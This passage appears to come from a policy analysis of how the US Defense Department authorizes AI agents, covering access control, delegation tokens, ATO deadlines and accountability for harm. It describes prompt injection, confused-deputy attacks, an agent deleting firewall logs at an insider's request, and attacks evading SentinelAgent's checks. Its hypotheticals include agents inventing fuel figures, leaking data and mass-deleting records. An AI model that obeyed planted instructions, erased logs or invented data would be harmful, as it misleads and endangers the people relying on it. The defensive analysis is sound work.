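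There is less evidence about user access, and the Army has not shown publicly whether a user can still open everything. GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that, a month after the memo, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey said the Army still wanted to adopt attribute-based access control and to label data so that protection would move with it. Axios reports that soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the vendors to allow a single login. That is sensible for a soldier under fire, but it makes the limits on what a user can open after logging in more important.

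### What carries over to an agent

NGC2 is a data platform, and none of the reported findings was about an AI agent. The access finding still applies to any agent that operates with its user's permissions on a platform with the same flaw, because the agent could read everything the user could. The agent may also do more damage, because a soldier who can open every file will probably open only a few, while an agent asked for "anything relevant to Thursday's convoy" may search all of them in a minute.

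The logging finding also applies to agents. Without a log, investigators can at least ask a soldier which files they opened, but they have no reliable way to learn what an agent read. The tools an agent calls are often third-party code, and an attacker who takes over a vulnerable tool may be able to use whatever access the agent gives it.

Chiulli based the "very high" rating on the possibility of an intruder, and it applies only to one platform as it was that September. The memo provides no evidence about how often an agent makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions. An agent on a fully repaired NGC2 could still draft a bad order.

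### The 2026 guidance from allied cyber agencies

Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency. One of the six, the National Security Agency, is part of DoD. The guidance does not bind authorizing officials, but an official who ignored it would probably have to explain why.

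The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says organizations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys. High-impact actions should require a credential issued for that action, and a central service should check permission at every request instead of once at startup. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

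The agencies explain the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent that has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The colleague who reads seven extra folders through the movement office's agent is exploiting the same weakness.

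In another example from the guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its account can write anywhere on the file system. An account with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the model had not flagged the request.

The guidance is less consistent about which tasks are suitable. Its introduction tells organizations to use agents *only* for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but its conclusion tells them to *begin* with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and its deployment section recommends increasing access and autonomy in phases. The introduction, read strictly, would rule out an agent that drafts convoy orders and most of what Army Cyber Command is building. The more plausible reading is that organizations should start with low-risk tasks and expand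 only as evidence accumulates. Summarizing road reports would be a reasonable start for the movement office.

This advice follows from well-established security principles, but the agencies do not measure how much each safeguard reduces harm, and their scenarios are invented. They acknowledge that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. An official who follows the guidance therefore has good reasons for the design but no tested estimate of the remaining risk.

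### SentinelAgent and chains of delegated authority

Narrow rights are harder to maintain when agents pass work to other agents. If the planner's agent asks a road agent for help, the road agent needs some access too, and the official needs to know that this access came from the planner. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes a system for this and links it to 20 controls in NIST's catalog.

Ordinary software called the Delegation Authority Service controls every handoff. It issues each agent a signed token that lists the agent's permissions, its task, the rules that apply and an expiry time. The token also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous token, so an investigator can follow the chain back to the person who started it. The service signs a new token only if the agent passing on permissions already holds all of them. An agent with access to three folders could give the road agent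 access to one of them, but not to a fourth.

This rule stops authority from growing, but it does not ensure least privilege. An agent with access to 50 folders could pass on access to all 50, since a set is a subset of itself. In Patil's design, the initial permissions come from the user's role, so a chain that starts from a broad role like those in DoD's present system may start with far too much access.

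The service also compares the wording of each subtask with the original request. It blocks calls to other programs that are not on the token's list and types of output that are not on a second list. If it detects a violation, it revokes the token and every token that descends from it.

The table gives five of the 20 controls. The last column applies them to the movement office.

| NIST control | SentinelAgent's interpretation | Example |
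|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum permissions for each subtask | The road agent gets one folder |
| Separation of duties | At least two agents for high-risk operations | One agent requests fuel and another approves it |
| Content of audit records | The full chain, with its purpose and rules | The log names the planner and both agents |
| Service identification | Agents authenticate one another | The road agent verifies who is calling |
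| Incident handling | Containment of a cascade | Revoking the first agent's token stops the road agent |

This mapping helps an assessor decide what a control written for people means for an agent. Some of the interpretations are debatable. Two people provide separation of duties because one may refuse what the other proposes, but two agents that use the same model may be misled by the same document.

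Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios from 13 areas of federal work, including 150 attacks and 366 legitimate tasks. The check on calls stopped 130 of the attacks, the check on outputs stopped the other 20, and neither blocked any legitimate tasks. But Patil's table does not list either check beside any of its 20 controls, so the result is not evidence that satisfying those controls, as the table interprets them, would stop the attacks.

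The perfect score is also weak evidence that the system would stop other kinds of attack. Patil designed both the system and the test, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that the checks could catch them. Further attacks using different methods also failed, but nobody outside the project had built an independent test. When attackers rephrased harmful requests in innocent language, the check on wording, used alone, caught only 3 of 23. The prototype's central service is about 350 lines of code, and an attacker who took it over could bypass every protection.

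SentinelAgent cannot detect a harmful action that uses a permitted call and produces a permitted type of output, which is its most important limit for the movement office. It would allow an order sending trucks down a mined road because it cannot distinguish that order from one sending them down a safe road.

### The case for broad access

The main argument for broad access is that agents are useful because they combine scattered data. Arguing for NGC2 in general, Rey complained that data was "siloed in all these different places" when soldiers needed it at the point of use, according to GovCIO. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* likewise called timely, integrated data critical to commanders' decisions.

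An official who counts only leaks will underestimate the harm narrow access can do. Suppose an agent that handles convoy orders can read only three of 50 folders. Nobody thought to include the engineers' folder, where a note reports that a bridge on the convoy's route will close on Thursday. An agent with access to all 50 might find the note, but this one would send the trucks to a closed bridge. If one task in 200 depends on a document outside the permitted folders, an agent with 1,000 tasks a day would lack a document it needs five times a day.

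The strongest reply is that an agent can reach scattered data without having access to all of it at once. An ordinary search program could look through the 50 folders for the road number and report that the engineers have a relevant note. A rule or the planner could then let the agent read that note for the rest of the task. Hidden text in a file could not redirect the search program, because the program does not follow instructions in the files it reads. The text could still lead the agent to request a harmful search, so the program should accept only simple terms, such as road numbers and dates.

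This works less well when nobody knows what to search for. An agent may have to read maintenance records from many units before it finds that the same engine part is failing in ten of them. The office could give that agent broad permission to read but no way to send or change anything. Someone cleared for the combined information would then check the finding. If another agent had to order the parts, that person could write the request from scratch, so that an instruction hidden in the maintenance records could not reach an agent able to act on it.

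## Deadlines, appeals and waivers that bear on the decision

Working out which folders an agent needs, testing it and checking its borrowed controls all take time, and the authorizing official who weighs the results usually has little of it. Carroll writes that officials are often generals or senior civilians who may be responsible for hundreds of systems, with only a handful of staff. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year.

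Suppose an official is responsible for 300 systems. If every approval lasts three years, 100 come up for renewal each year, or about two a week. Some approvals last only one year, because the official is unwilling to accept the risk for longer or the program has no guaranteed funding after that. If all 300 lasted one year, the office would have more than one renewal every working day, not counting new systems. Five staff members, each working 220 days a year, could spend less than four working days on each renewal.

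### Blame for a breach, none for delay

According to Carroll, an official is legally safe refusing, asking for more documents or putting off the decision, but may be blamed for a breach after approving quickly. No mechanism holds the official accountable for the harm a delay causes. Program managers have the opposite incentive, because their superiors judge them on delivering a visible capability on time and within budget, and the result of good security is mostly that nothing happens.

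DoD deliberately put cybersecurity authority under the CIO and acquisition authority under a separate under secretary so that cost and schedule pressures do not override security. But this leaves nobody responsible for the total time the process takes. Program managers blame the authorizing officials' reviews, the officials blame incomplete documents, and contractors blame changing requirements.

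Carroll adds that officials aren't responsible for the budget, so they can demand controls that use up a program's money without bearing the cost. In NIST's guidance, by contrast, the official typically controls the system's budget or runs the mission it supports, and so would be hurt by a delay as well as by a breach. An official whom DoD appoints for a whole field, such as aircraft or finance, may do neither for a particular system.

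Some of the delay starts before an authorizing official sees the system. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that three of the five weapons programs it reviewed had no cybersecurity process requirements in their contracts at award. Contractors told the auditors they could not work out from phrases such as "comply with the RMF" what the government wanted. They may learn what the official expects only after building the system.

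### How programs choose an official

DoD divides authority by service, mission and technology, and the divisions overlap. In Carroll's hypothetical drone swarm, a program manager could start with the Air Force's official for aircraft, the Army's for security forces, the Navy's for research and development, or the Defense Information Systems Agency. A system that monitors buildings on an Air Force base could fall under the civil engineering official, the security forces official or both.

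Officials tend to favor established programs they already know, so the manager of a new program may contact all of them just to find one who has time. To an outsider, this looks much like a search for an official with low standards, and word of mouth will identify both kinds of official. The lenient official is also faster, since a shallow review takes less time.

The directory of officials that Congress ordered, which Carroll could not find, would only partly help. Under the U.S. Code, DoD had until September 2025 to set it up. The directory must list each official's contact details and completed training. It doesn't have to list the systems or missions the official covers, or the length of the queue, so a program manager could have the complete list and still not know whom to ask about a drone.

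### Three clocks for one approval

Without the baseline figures that Carroll looked for, people have to rely on estimates, which start from different dates. Program managers count from the contract award, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and officials from the day they receive a complete package.

Suppose a company wins a contract on 1 January 2025, gets clear requirements on 1 September 2025, submits a complete package on 1 June 2026 and receives its ATO on 1 September 2026. The approval took 20 months for the program manager, who counts from the contract award, 12 for the contractor, who counts from the clear requirements, and three for the official, who counts from the complete package. All three figures are accurate, but they appear to conflict because they start from different dates.

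Carroll writes that nearly all claims of an "ATO in a day" concern programs that already had an automated development process and a working relationship with an official.

### What section 1521 requires

Section 1521 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 adds "mandatory timelines" for authorizing officials' work on ATOs for cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

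Carroll's summary of the section includes expedited reviews and appeals for delayed authorizations, and an escalation process for stalled approvals. DoD must also send Congress biannual reports on ATO decisions, denials, workforce qualifications and possible improvements to the RMF.

An earlier House version was more specific about appeals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed* reported in July 2025 that this version would have created an ATO Expedited Appeals Board, which could take over an application left undecided for 180 days. The DoD CIO would have set the ordinary time limit. A House Armed Services subcommittee print lists a section with the same title as the enacted one, but Carroll's summary of the enacted section mentions neither a board nor a number of days, so a program should not assume that it can appeal after 180 days.

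The summaries describe deadlines for an official's decision and consequences for missing them. They do not describe a new standard for acceptable risk or automatic approval when a deadline passes. An official can still refuse to authorize the movement agent if they find its risk unacceptable, as long as they do so on time.

The written justification could affect officials' behavior most, but Carroll describes it once as a duty to explain delays and once as a duty to explain denials. A busy official who had to explain only delays could avoid the paperwork by refusing quickly, while one who had to explain only denials could avoid it by continuing to ask for documents. Requiring reasons for both would prevent this, but it would make approval the easiest answer for an official who is short of time.

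In many cases, a time limit on officials also does not affect most of the total time. In the 20-month example, a two-month limit on the final decision would save one month. If Carroll is right that newcomers lose the most time early on, while finding an official and learning the requirements, Congress has set a deadline for a later stage that delays them less. She bases this view on practitioners' accounts, not measurements.

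It also matters when DoD starts the clock. If it starts only when the package is complete, an official can restart it by returning the package for one missing form. If it starts at the first submission, a contractor can send in a half-finished package and later blame the official for the delay.

A deadline also does not add staff. If the office with 1,100 working days and 300 packages had been spending five days on each, it could finish only 220 a year. To meet a deadline for all 300, it would have to cut each review to under four days, hire about two more people, or refuse the packages that looked hardest. An agent would probably be among the hardest, because few assessors have seen one before. The reports to Congress could show which of these the office did if they included staff numbers and the days spent on each review as well as the number of approvals.

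Systems outside the cloud may get no deadline. The movement agent on GenAI.mil would probably get one, but an agent that runs on a drone's own computer might not. Carroll makes the same point about Congress's reforms in general, which were mostly written on the assumption that software is built for the cloud. She wrote in August 2026 that it "remains to be seen" whether DoD will apply the timelines and escalation rigorously enough to change behavior.

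### The January 2026 waiver team

DoD's leaders were also losing patience with the ATO process. Katie Arrington, then acting CIO, called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic" in 2025. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to ATOs as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

In a speech, Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the War Department's article on the speech, the team can waive non-statutory requirements and bring the deputy secretary anything that slows AI. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was to define measures of deployment speed for its leading projects within 30 days and report on them at least monthly.

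Hegseth also promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". An official who heard that might reasonably conclude that refusing to authorize a system could now damage their career. Before, almost all the personal danger came from approving a system that failed. The new pressure offsets the old one, but fearing the secretary more than a breach gives an official no better reason to judge a system's risk correctly. The War Department's article mentions measures of speed but no measure of security failures.

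### What the team could waive

Whether the team can waive a requirement depends on the requirement's source. The article on the speech does not list the requirements the team may waive, so the next table is inferred from the laws and DoD's instruction.

| Requirement | Source | Could the team waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk, test safeguards and reduce risk to an acceptable level | FISMA | No |
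| Have a CIO with department-wide duties | Statute | No |
| Send disputes over reused security analyses to the CIO or a designee | 2025 defense act | No |
| Meet timelines and report to Congress | 2026 defense act | No |
| Follow federal security standards | Standards that FISMA makes binding | Probably not |
| Hold a valid ATO before operating | DoD instruction | Possibly, but the duties under FISMA would remain |
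| Get the component CIO's review of a high or very high risk | DoD instruction | Probably |
| Use one official's preferred forms | Local practice | Yes |

The fifth row is the least obvious. FISMA, in the U.S. Code (2020), requires agencies to follow federal security standards, White House policies and the separate standards for national security systems. A statute therefore makes these rules binding, though one could call them non-statutory because Congress did not write them. The safer reading is that the team can waive only rules that DoD made for itself and that no law requires it to follow.

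It is harder to say whether the team could waive the ATO itself. FISMA never mentions authorizing officials. The 2025 defense act defines one, in the U.S. Code, as an officer who may assume responsibility for operating a system "at an acceptable level of risk", and it takes its definition of an ATO from a White House circular. These definitions do not by themselves require every system to have an ATO. DoD's own instruction requires one before a system runs, so the team might be able to excuse a system from that rule. But FISMA would still require a senior official to assess the system's risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. DoD would make much the same decision without an ATO, and would have less of a record of it.

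The team's place in the organization could also create a conflict of interest. The U.S. Code sets out the CIO's responsibilities, while the team belongs to an under secretary whose office exists to develop technology. If that office waived the component CIO's review of a very risky agent, it would remove a check by people outside the group that wants the agent deployed. DoD separated security from acquisition to prevent this kind of conflict.

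Other waivers would save time without removing any evidence about the system. Carroll reports that some offices mark blank templates as controlled unclassified information, keep unclassified paperwork on classified networks, or put their forms on websites that only their own service can open. As a result, an applicant may wait weeks for permission to read a blank form. These restrictions would be good ones for the team to abolish first.

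The War Department's article gives no example of a requirement the team had already waived. Hegseth said the department would use AI "securely and within the laws", which suggests that he did not intend the team to replace the security decision.

### Does delay belong in the risk decision?

If the staff currently make more mistakes than the agent would, every month of review does harm. The former intelligence officer who blamed civilian deaths on delayed software fixes was describing such harm. Carroll also notes that ordinary users are much more likely to suffer from slow networks and failing software than from a targeted attack. On this view, an official who counts only the harm the system might do overlooks the harm caused by delaying it.

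Suppose the movement staff issue 12 wrong orders a month by hand and would issue four with the agent. Each month of delay then results in eight wrong orders that the agent would have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw that would cause 300 wrong orders before anyone noticed, and that the review would find it. The review then prevents 30 wrong orders on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 3.75 months.

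More generally, if the chance of the flaw is *q*, the longest worthwhile review is 300*q*/8 months. At 20% that is seven and a half months, and at 2% it is about three weeks. If the review would find only half of such flaws, these times halve. The calculation supports counting delay, since a review can last too long, but not always going faster, because the longest worthwhile review depends heavily on how likely the flaw is.

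The legal wording gives this argument some support. The 2025 act's definition of an authorizing official refers to risk to operations, "including mission", and the mission suffers if a convoy goes astray because the staff lacked a tool. But the definition is about the risk of operating a system and doesn't mention the risk of going without one. An official who counts delay as a risk is therefore extending the text, though in a sensible direction.

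One objection is that delay and compromise harm different people. Delay hurts the drivers who follow wrong orders. If the agent lets an intruder into the maintenance database, the harm may fall on 29 other commands that never used the agent. Subtracting one group's losses from another's benefits hides this difference. A compromise can also last longer than a delay, since an official can approve an agent next week but cannot take back a stolen list of unit locations.

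But the drivers did not agree to the delay either, so the objection applies to waiting as well as to approving. The objection supports involving the other commands, or an official above all 30, more than it supports leaving delay out of the comparison. It also means an official should give extra weight to irreversible harm. In Carroll's examples from Ukraine, both sides of the comparison are large. Rapid adoption of commercial technology helped the country keep fighting, while Russia's combined cyber and physical attacks on its power grid caused an estimated five weeks of blackouts in total.

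The lack of evidence is a more serious difficulty. If the movement office has completed 300 test runs without a failure, it can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, whether the official decides on day 60 or day 180. A deadline can force a decision without strengthening the evidence for it. The office's claim about the harm caused by delay may depend on the same missing tests. If the agent would issue 20 wrong orders a month instead of four, each month of delay prevents eight wrong orders.

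This is why the intelligence officer's account is more persuasive for a patch than for a new agent. The benefit of approving a tested fix for a known fault is fairly clear. An office that urgently wants a new agent still has to show that the agent will help. A trial alongside the staff would help estimate the agent's mistakes and benefits.

### Approving only what the evidence supports

When time runs out, the official can grant a restricted approval instead of full approval or a refusal. For example, the movement office might get a 60-day approval that only lets its agent save drafts for one depot. The staff would get some help immediately, and the official would get results from real work.

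The restriction has to match the danger. Limiting the agent to one depot out of ten of equal size should reduce the number of wrong orders by about 90%. But if the agent can still read the records of all ten, an intruder who takes it over can steal as much as before. An official with little evidence about how the agent handles hidden instructions should therefore care more about limiting what it can access than how much work it does.

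Officials have a reason to distrust partial approvals. In Carroll's drone example, the official demands every control at the start, fearing that the program will do no more security work once it has its ATO, because approval is the official's only leverage. Carroll suggests creating more leverage, for instance by paying contractors extra to fix threats quickly or by automatically removing systems whose owners leave known vulnerabilities unrepaired.

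Partial approvals also add work for officials who are already short of time. Suppose half of the 300 systems have three-year approvals and the other half have conditions that the official must review every six months. The office then has 50 renewals and 300 reviews a year, compared with 100 renewals if every approval lasted three years. With that many reviews, reviewers may start extending the conditions without looking at the results, so that temporary approvals become permanent.

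The software can enforce an expiry date without waiting for a reviewer. When the 60 days end, the platform could stop the agent from opening depot records unless the official has renewed the agent's permission. The movement office would then have to produce its test results to keep using the agent, and an overworked official could no longer extend the risk by doing nothing.

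## Who answers for harm done by an approved agent

Suppose the official renews the movement agent's 60-day approval after seeing good test results and lets the agent send orders for all ten depots. A month later, the agent sends a convoy down a mined road, and an explosion injures two drivers. The agent had a valid ATO, and nobody had broken into it. An investigator who asks who was "accountable" could mean four things.

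A duty is a job someone had before the harm occurred, such as keeping the road reports current. People are answerable if they have to explain what they decided and why, even if the decision was sound. They deserve blame if they could have done better with what they knew or should have known. They are liable to punishment if a rule sets a penalty and somebody has the power to impose it.

The official in this example has to explain the renewal but deserves little blame if the tests were good. An engineer who knew about the mines but forgot to update the road report deserves more blame, despite having no part in approving the agent.

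DoD's rules use "accountable" without separating these meanings. *Enabling Cyberspace Accountability of DoD Components and Information Systems* (2020), a temporary DoD memo, makes people accountable for their decisions on cyber risk but also tells component heads to hold staff accountable for "outcomes". The 2022 instruction that absorbed the memo makes personnel accountable, "as appropriate", for their decisions.

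A good decision to approve a system can still turn out badly. If officials approve 100 systems, each with a 5% chance of serious harm in a year, about five will do serious harm even if every rating was correct. Punishing the officials who approved those five would mostly punish bad luck, but excusing them all would protect any who never read the authorization package. To distinguish bad luck from negligence, an investigator needs a record of what each official knew when signing.

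### What each person controls and knows

The table applies the roles to the movement agent. The middle columns are partly inferred, since what people know depends on the office.

| Role | Controls | Probably knows | Formally answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | Whether the system runs, and on what conditions | What the package contains | Operating the system at an acceptable risk |
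| System owner | Settings, accounts and updates | How the system has changed | Keeping the system within the terms of its ATO |
| Information owner | Who may use the data | How sensitive the data is | Rules for using and protecting the data |
| Common control provider | Shared safeguards, such as login and logs | Faults in those safeguards | Running and monitoring them, and reporting weaknesses |
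| Commander | The mission, the staff and how much they rely on the agent | What a mistake would cost | The command's own decisions about risk |
| User | Requests, and often instructions | The task at hand | Following orders and the rules of use |
| Vendor | The model and its new versions | How it trained and tested the model | Whatever the contract requires |

The people who know the model best are the least accountable for the harm it does. A vendor may have run thousands of tests that the authorizing official never sees, but Carroll describes contractors' accountability as "variable based on contract terms". The same is true of the organizations that run shared IT services. The authorizing official and the program manager report to different superiors, so if they disagree, the lowest-ranking official with authority over both may be the deputy secretary.

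Whoever appoints an authorizing official remains accountable for what that official does. The U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025) reserves the role for generals, senior executives and their equivalents, and keeps the Army's CIO "accountable for any and all actions" they take under the delegation. A separate network authorizing official approves each connection to the Army's network and must also be in a position to accept risk formally. If an agent does harm over that network, two officials who considered different risks could therefore have signed approvals involving the agent.

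If a system's risk is still high or very high after an initial review, the U.S. Army convenes a three-star council to make recommendations for the decision. The CIO and the deputy chief of staff for operations chair it together. The council brings in senior people who understand the mission, but it also gives each of them a reason to think somebody else made the decision.

### Many hands and the nearest person

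Political theorists use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible when many contribute to a government's decisions. Dennis Thompson introduced it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where he rejected two common solutions. He objected to blaming whoever is at the top because that ignores what that person could have done. He also objected to blaming the whole organization, since that treats careful and careless officials alike.

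Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by what they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. Ignorance can be an excuse, but a poor one for an official who had a duty to find out. On this approach, one person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If the system owner hides a failed test and the official never asks for the results, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had done nothing wrong.

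In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that people can take the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. She argued that they protect the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where much of the public blame fell on the operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of it fell on the pilots.

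The officer who checks the movement agent's drafts could easily end up in this position. At 1,000 drafts a day, an officer working eight hours without a break has about 29 seconds for each. If a bad order gets through, the officer's name is on it, and the obvious finding is that the officer failed to catch the error, though the person who set the volume probably deserves more of the blame.

An authorizing official with hundreds of systems and few staff may look like a crumple zone too. The comparison is weaker because the official is a senior leader who could have refused to sign or imposed a limit. But it partly holds if superiors make refusal dangerous to the official's career and then leave the official to explain the failure alone.

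### The accountability gap

One argument holds that agents can do harm for which nobody answers:

1. The authorizing official answers only for risks that the official accepted.
2. Acceptance covers only risks that somebody disclosed or that the official could have foreseen.
3. Some harmful behavior by agents is neither disclosed nor foreseeable.
4. So nobody answers for that behavior.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises show at most that the authorizing official does not answer for the behavior. It would follow only if nobody else answered for it either, which is doubtful when six other roles have duties of their own.

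The first premise has some support in the 2022 instruction, which requires DoD to enforce accountability for "cybersecurity risk accepted". But NIST defines the authorizing official as someone who can assume "responsibility and accountability for operating a system", without limiting this to a list of accepted risks. The official's duty also continues after signing, so one who ignores a month of strange orders answers for that month even if the approval was faultless. The premise is more plausible when applied to punishment, since disciplining someone for a danger nobody could have known about would be unfair.

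The second premise resembles a point about consent to surgery, that a patient who signs a form listing the risk of infection has not agreed to an operation on the wrong leg. Similarly, an official who accepts the risk that an agent will write bad drafts has arguably not accepted the risk that it will email the unit's location to a contractor. NIST warns that officials may take a narrow view and approve systems without fully understanding the risks to the whole organization.

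The usual reply is that an official who knowingly accepts uncertainty has made a decision and must answer for it. After 300 clean test runs, the official knows that the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten wrong orders a day, but cannot know which orders will be wrong or why. An official who approves the agent anyway chooses to run that risk and answers for it, just as a commander answers for sending out a patrol in fog without knowing what it will meet.

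An official who approves an agent accepts some uncertainty about what it will do, but should be able to state the limits of that uncertainty. If signing meant accepting every harm the agent might ever do, the official would have as much to explain after an unforeseeable accident as after a careless approval. An official can reasonably accept not knowing what an agent will write if all it can do is read three folders and save drafts. If an unknown flaw in the platform then lets the agent send orders, the resulting harm falls outside the risk the official accepted, and the platform's owner has more to explain.

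Whether the third premise is true depends on how specifically the behavior is described. An official could not have predicted that an agent would drop the word "possibly" from one report about a bridge, but could have predicted that it would sometimes distort a report. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's study of how the services buy AI, section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a DoD policy that addresses data leakage, model tampering and adversarial prompt injection, among other threats. Prompt injection is the use of planted text to redirect a model, and an official who approves an agent that reads outside email can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

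Some agent behavior surprises even specialists, as when supposedly isolated agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But after one such incident, officials cannot use surprise as an excuse for the next. An official who approved a test range in June 2026 might reasonably have trusted its isolation, but by October an official approving a similar range should have asked somebody to test it.

Somebody still has to explain why the agent had the access it used, so the argument does not establish that nobody answers for unforeseen behavior. It does establish that there may be nobody to blame when everyone did their job well and the agent did harm anyway, as can also happen with bridges and medicines. The greater danger with agents is that each of seven people did slightly less than they should have, and that the logs are too poor to identify them.

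### An agent tells the wrong reader

Suppose a planner shares the movement agent with 40 colleagues. The agent's account can open 12 folders, but one colleague is cleared for only five of them. When that colleague asks why Thursday's convoy is late, the agent answers that a unit is moving to a new position, which it learned from a folder the colleague cannot open. Every access check worked, because the folder's rules allowed the agent's account to read it.

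The planner could have prevented this by not sharing the agent. The platform's owner could have prevented it for everyone by having the software check the reader's rights before showing an answer. The information owner could have refused to let a shared agent read the folder, but only if the access request showed that 40 people would use the agent. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) gives the information owner or system owner the job of approving access based on need, but does not specify which of them must ask who is using an agent's account.

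If the package described this design, the authorizing official should have asked about it, since the confused deputy problem is well known. The colleague did nothing wrong by asking about a late convoy. Most of the blame probably belongs to the platform's owner if the sharing button came without a warning, and to the planner if the planner ignored a clear one.

A senior order could change who answers for the harm. Courtney reports that a January 2026 memo from Hegseth lets the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office direct the release of any DoD data to "cleared users with valid purpose". If that office overruled an information owner who wanted to keep the folder closed, the office would have to answer for the release. But the order would cover only readers with the clearance and a valid purpose, so it would not excuse a design that shows the data to anyone who can open the agent.

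### A new model arrives on Monday

In the next example, the movement office changes nothing, but its agent runs on a shared platform whose owner replaces the model over the weekend with the vendor's latest version. When a fuel figure was missing, the old model stopped and sent a request for help, whereas the new one fills in a plausible estimate. On Monday, a convoy runs out of fuel on an exposed road because of such an estimate.

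The platform's owner was in the best position to prevent this, either by spending five hours on a 300-task test that included a few missing figures or by keeping the old model available until the offices had tried the new one. The duties that NIST's crosswalk lists for system or information owners include assessing the risk of "all changes to their systems."

The rules for inherited controls help less here because they cover safeguards, and a model's tendency to guess fuel figures is not one. A platform provider could correctly update all its security documents without mentioning the change. The movement office can be blamed for not testing the new model only if someone told it there was one.

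The vendor could have warned its customers that the new model asked for help less often, if it knew, but it had no way of knowing that an Army office used the model to fuel convoys. The platform's authorizing official also cannot pass all responsibility to the vendor. NIST expects an organization to make sure that outside providers supply the information it needs for decisions about risk. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security over Cloud Computing Technologies at Select Department of Energy Locations* (2023) explains that using a cloud service shifts some responsibility to the provider, but the department must still identify and accept the risk.

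Part of the responsibility may lie higher up. Courtney writes that Hegseth's memo requires arrangements with vendors that let DoD deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and that the services' current authorization processes take three to six months or longer. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The secretary is accepting uncertainty on behalf of the whole department, so he should have to explain that decision if the schedule leaves no time for necessary tests. The decision does not excuse skipping a test that takes five hours.

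### A junior user edits a shared database

A private in the maintenance section builds an agent to remove duplicate vehicle records. The private's account can edit a database that 30 commands share. The agent mistakes similar serial numbers for duplicates and deletes 400 genuine records in ten minutes. The next morning, several commands cannot find their trucks on the roster.

The private could have tried the agent on a copy of the database, if one was available. A supervisor could have asked what the agent was for. But the private may have had no way of knowing that an edit in one office would affect 30 commands, and the platform made it easy to connect the agent. Elish's warning is most relevant here because the log contains only the private's name.

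Several people with more authority could have limited the damage. The database's owner could have capped each account at 50 deletions a day, which would have saved 350 of the 400 records. The information owner could have let junior staff propose deletions but not make them. The platform's owner could have required separate approval before an agent used an account's editing rights. Any of these measures would also have protected the database from a clerk's mistakes.

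The officials who authorized the platform and the database each had a reason to leave responsibility for the connection to the other. NIST allows officials to authorize a system jointly if they document an agreement, and joint authorization seems well suited to a connection that lets agents edit shared records. Without an agreement, each official can truthfully say that their own system worked as approved.

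The emergency procedures might not have helped, because a watch officer would probably not have noticed within ten minutes that a valid account had made 400 edits. The records could be restored afterward if the provider had kept backups and somebody could tell which deletions were wrong.

How much blame the private deserves depends on what warnings the software gave. If it displayed "these changes affect 30 commands" and the private clicked through, some discipline might be fair. If the private merely used a feature the platform offered, punishment would teach other junior staff to hide their agents, which would make the next accident harder to trace.

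### Documented consequences for authorizing officials

There appears to be no public case in which DoD punished an authorizing official for accepting a risk that later caused harm. Inspector general reports, DoD's rules and the Army's guidance on appointments provide for reviews and evaluations, but none describes anyone losing a post, a promotion or pay over such a decision.

The closest rule, in the Department of Defense's 2022 instruction, requires components to include authorizing officials' cybersecurity duties in the officials' annual performance evaluations. A bad evaluation can hurt a career, but the instruction's accountability provisions do not specify a penalty. The scorecards DoD created in 2020 measure components, for example on whether they completed urgent tasks from Cyber Command, and would not identify an official who approved a bad system.

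In the most relevant audit, from 2023, the DoD Office of Inspector General examined five Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps systems that used commercial cloud services and found that the authorizing officials had not reviewed all the required documents. According to the Department of War's summary, this happened in both the original approvals and the later periodic reviews.

The officials had failed in a duty. The published remedy was a recommendation from the DoD Office of Inspector General that the Air Force's CIO have the officials for two of the systems reevaluate their approvals, including the missing documents. The inspector general's listing still shows this recommendation as open.

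The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the Navy's CIO thought some of the audit's findings might rest on a misunderstanding of DoD's cloud security guide or of what officials had told the auditors. It is hard to hold officials responsible for missing a step if they and the auditors disagree about whether it was required.

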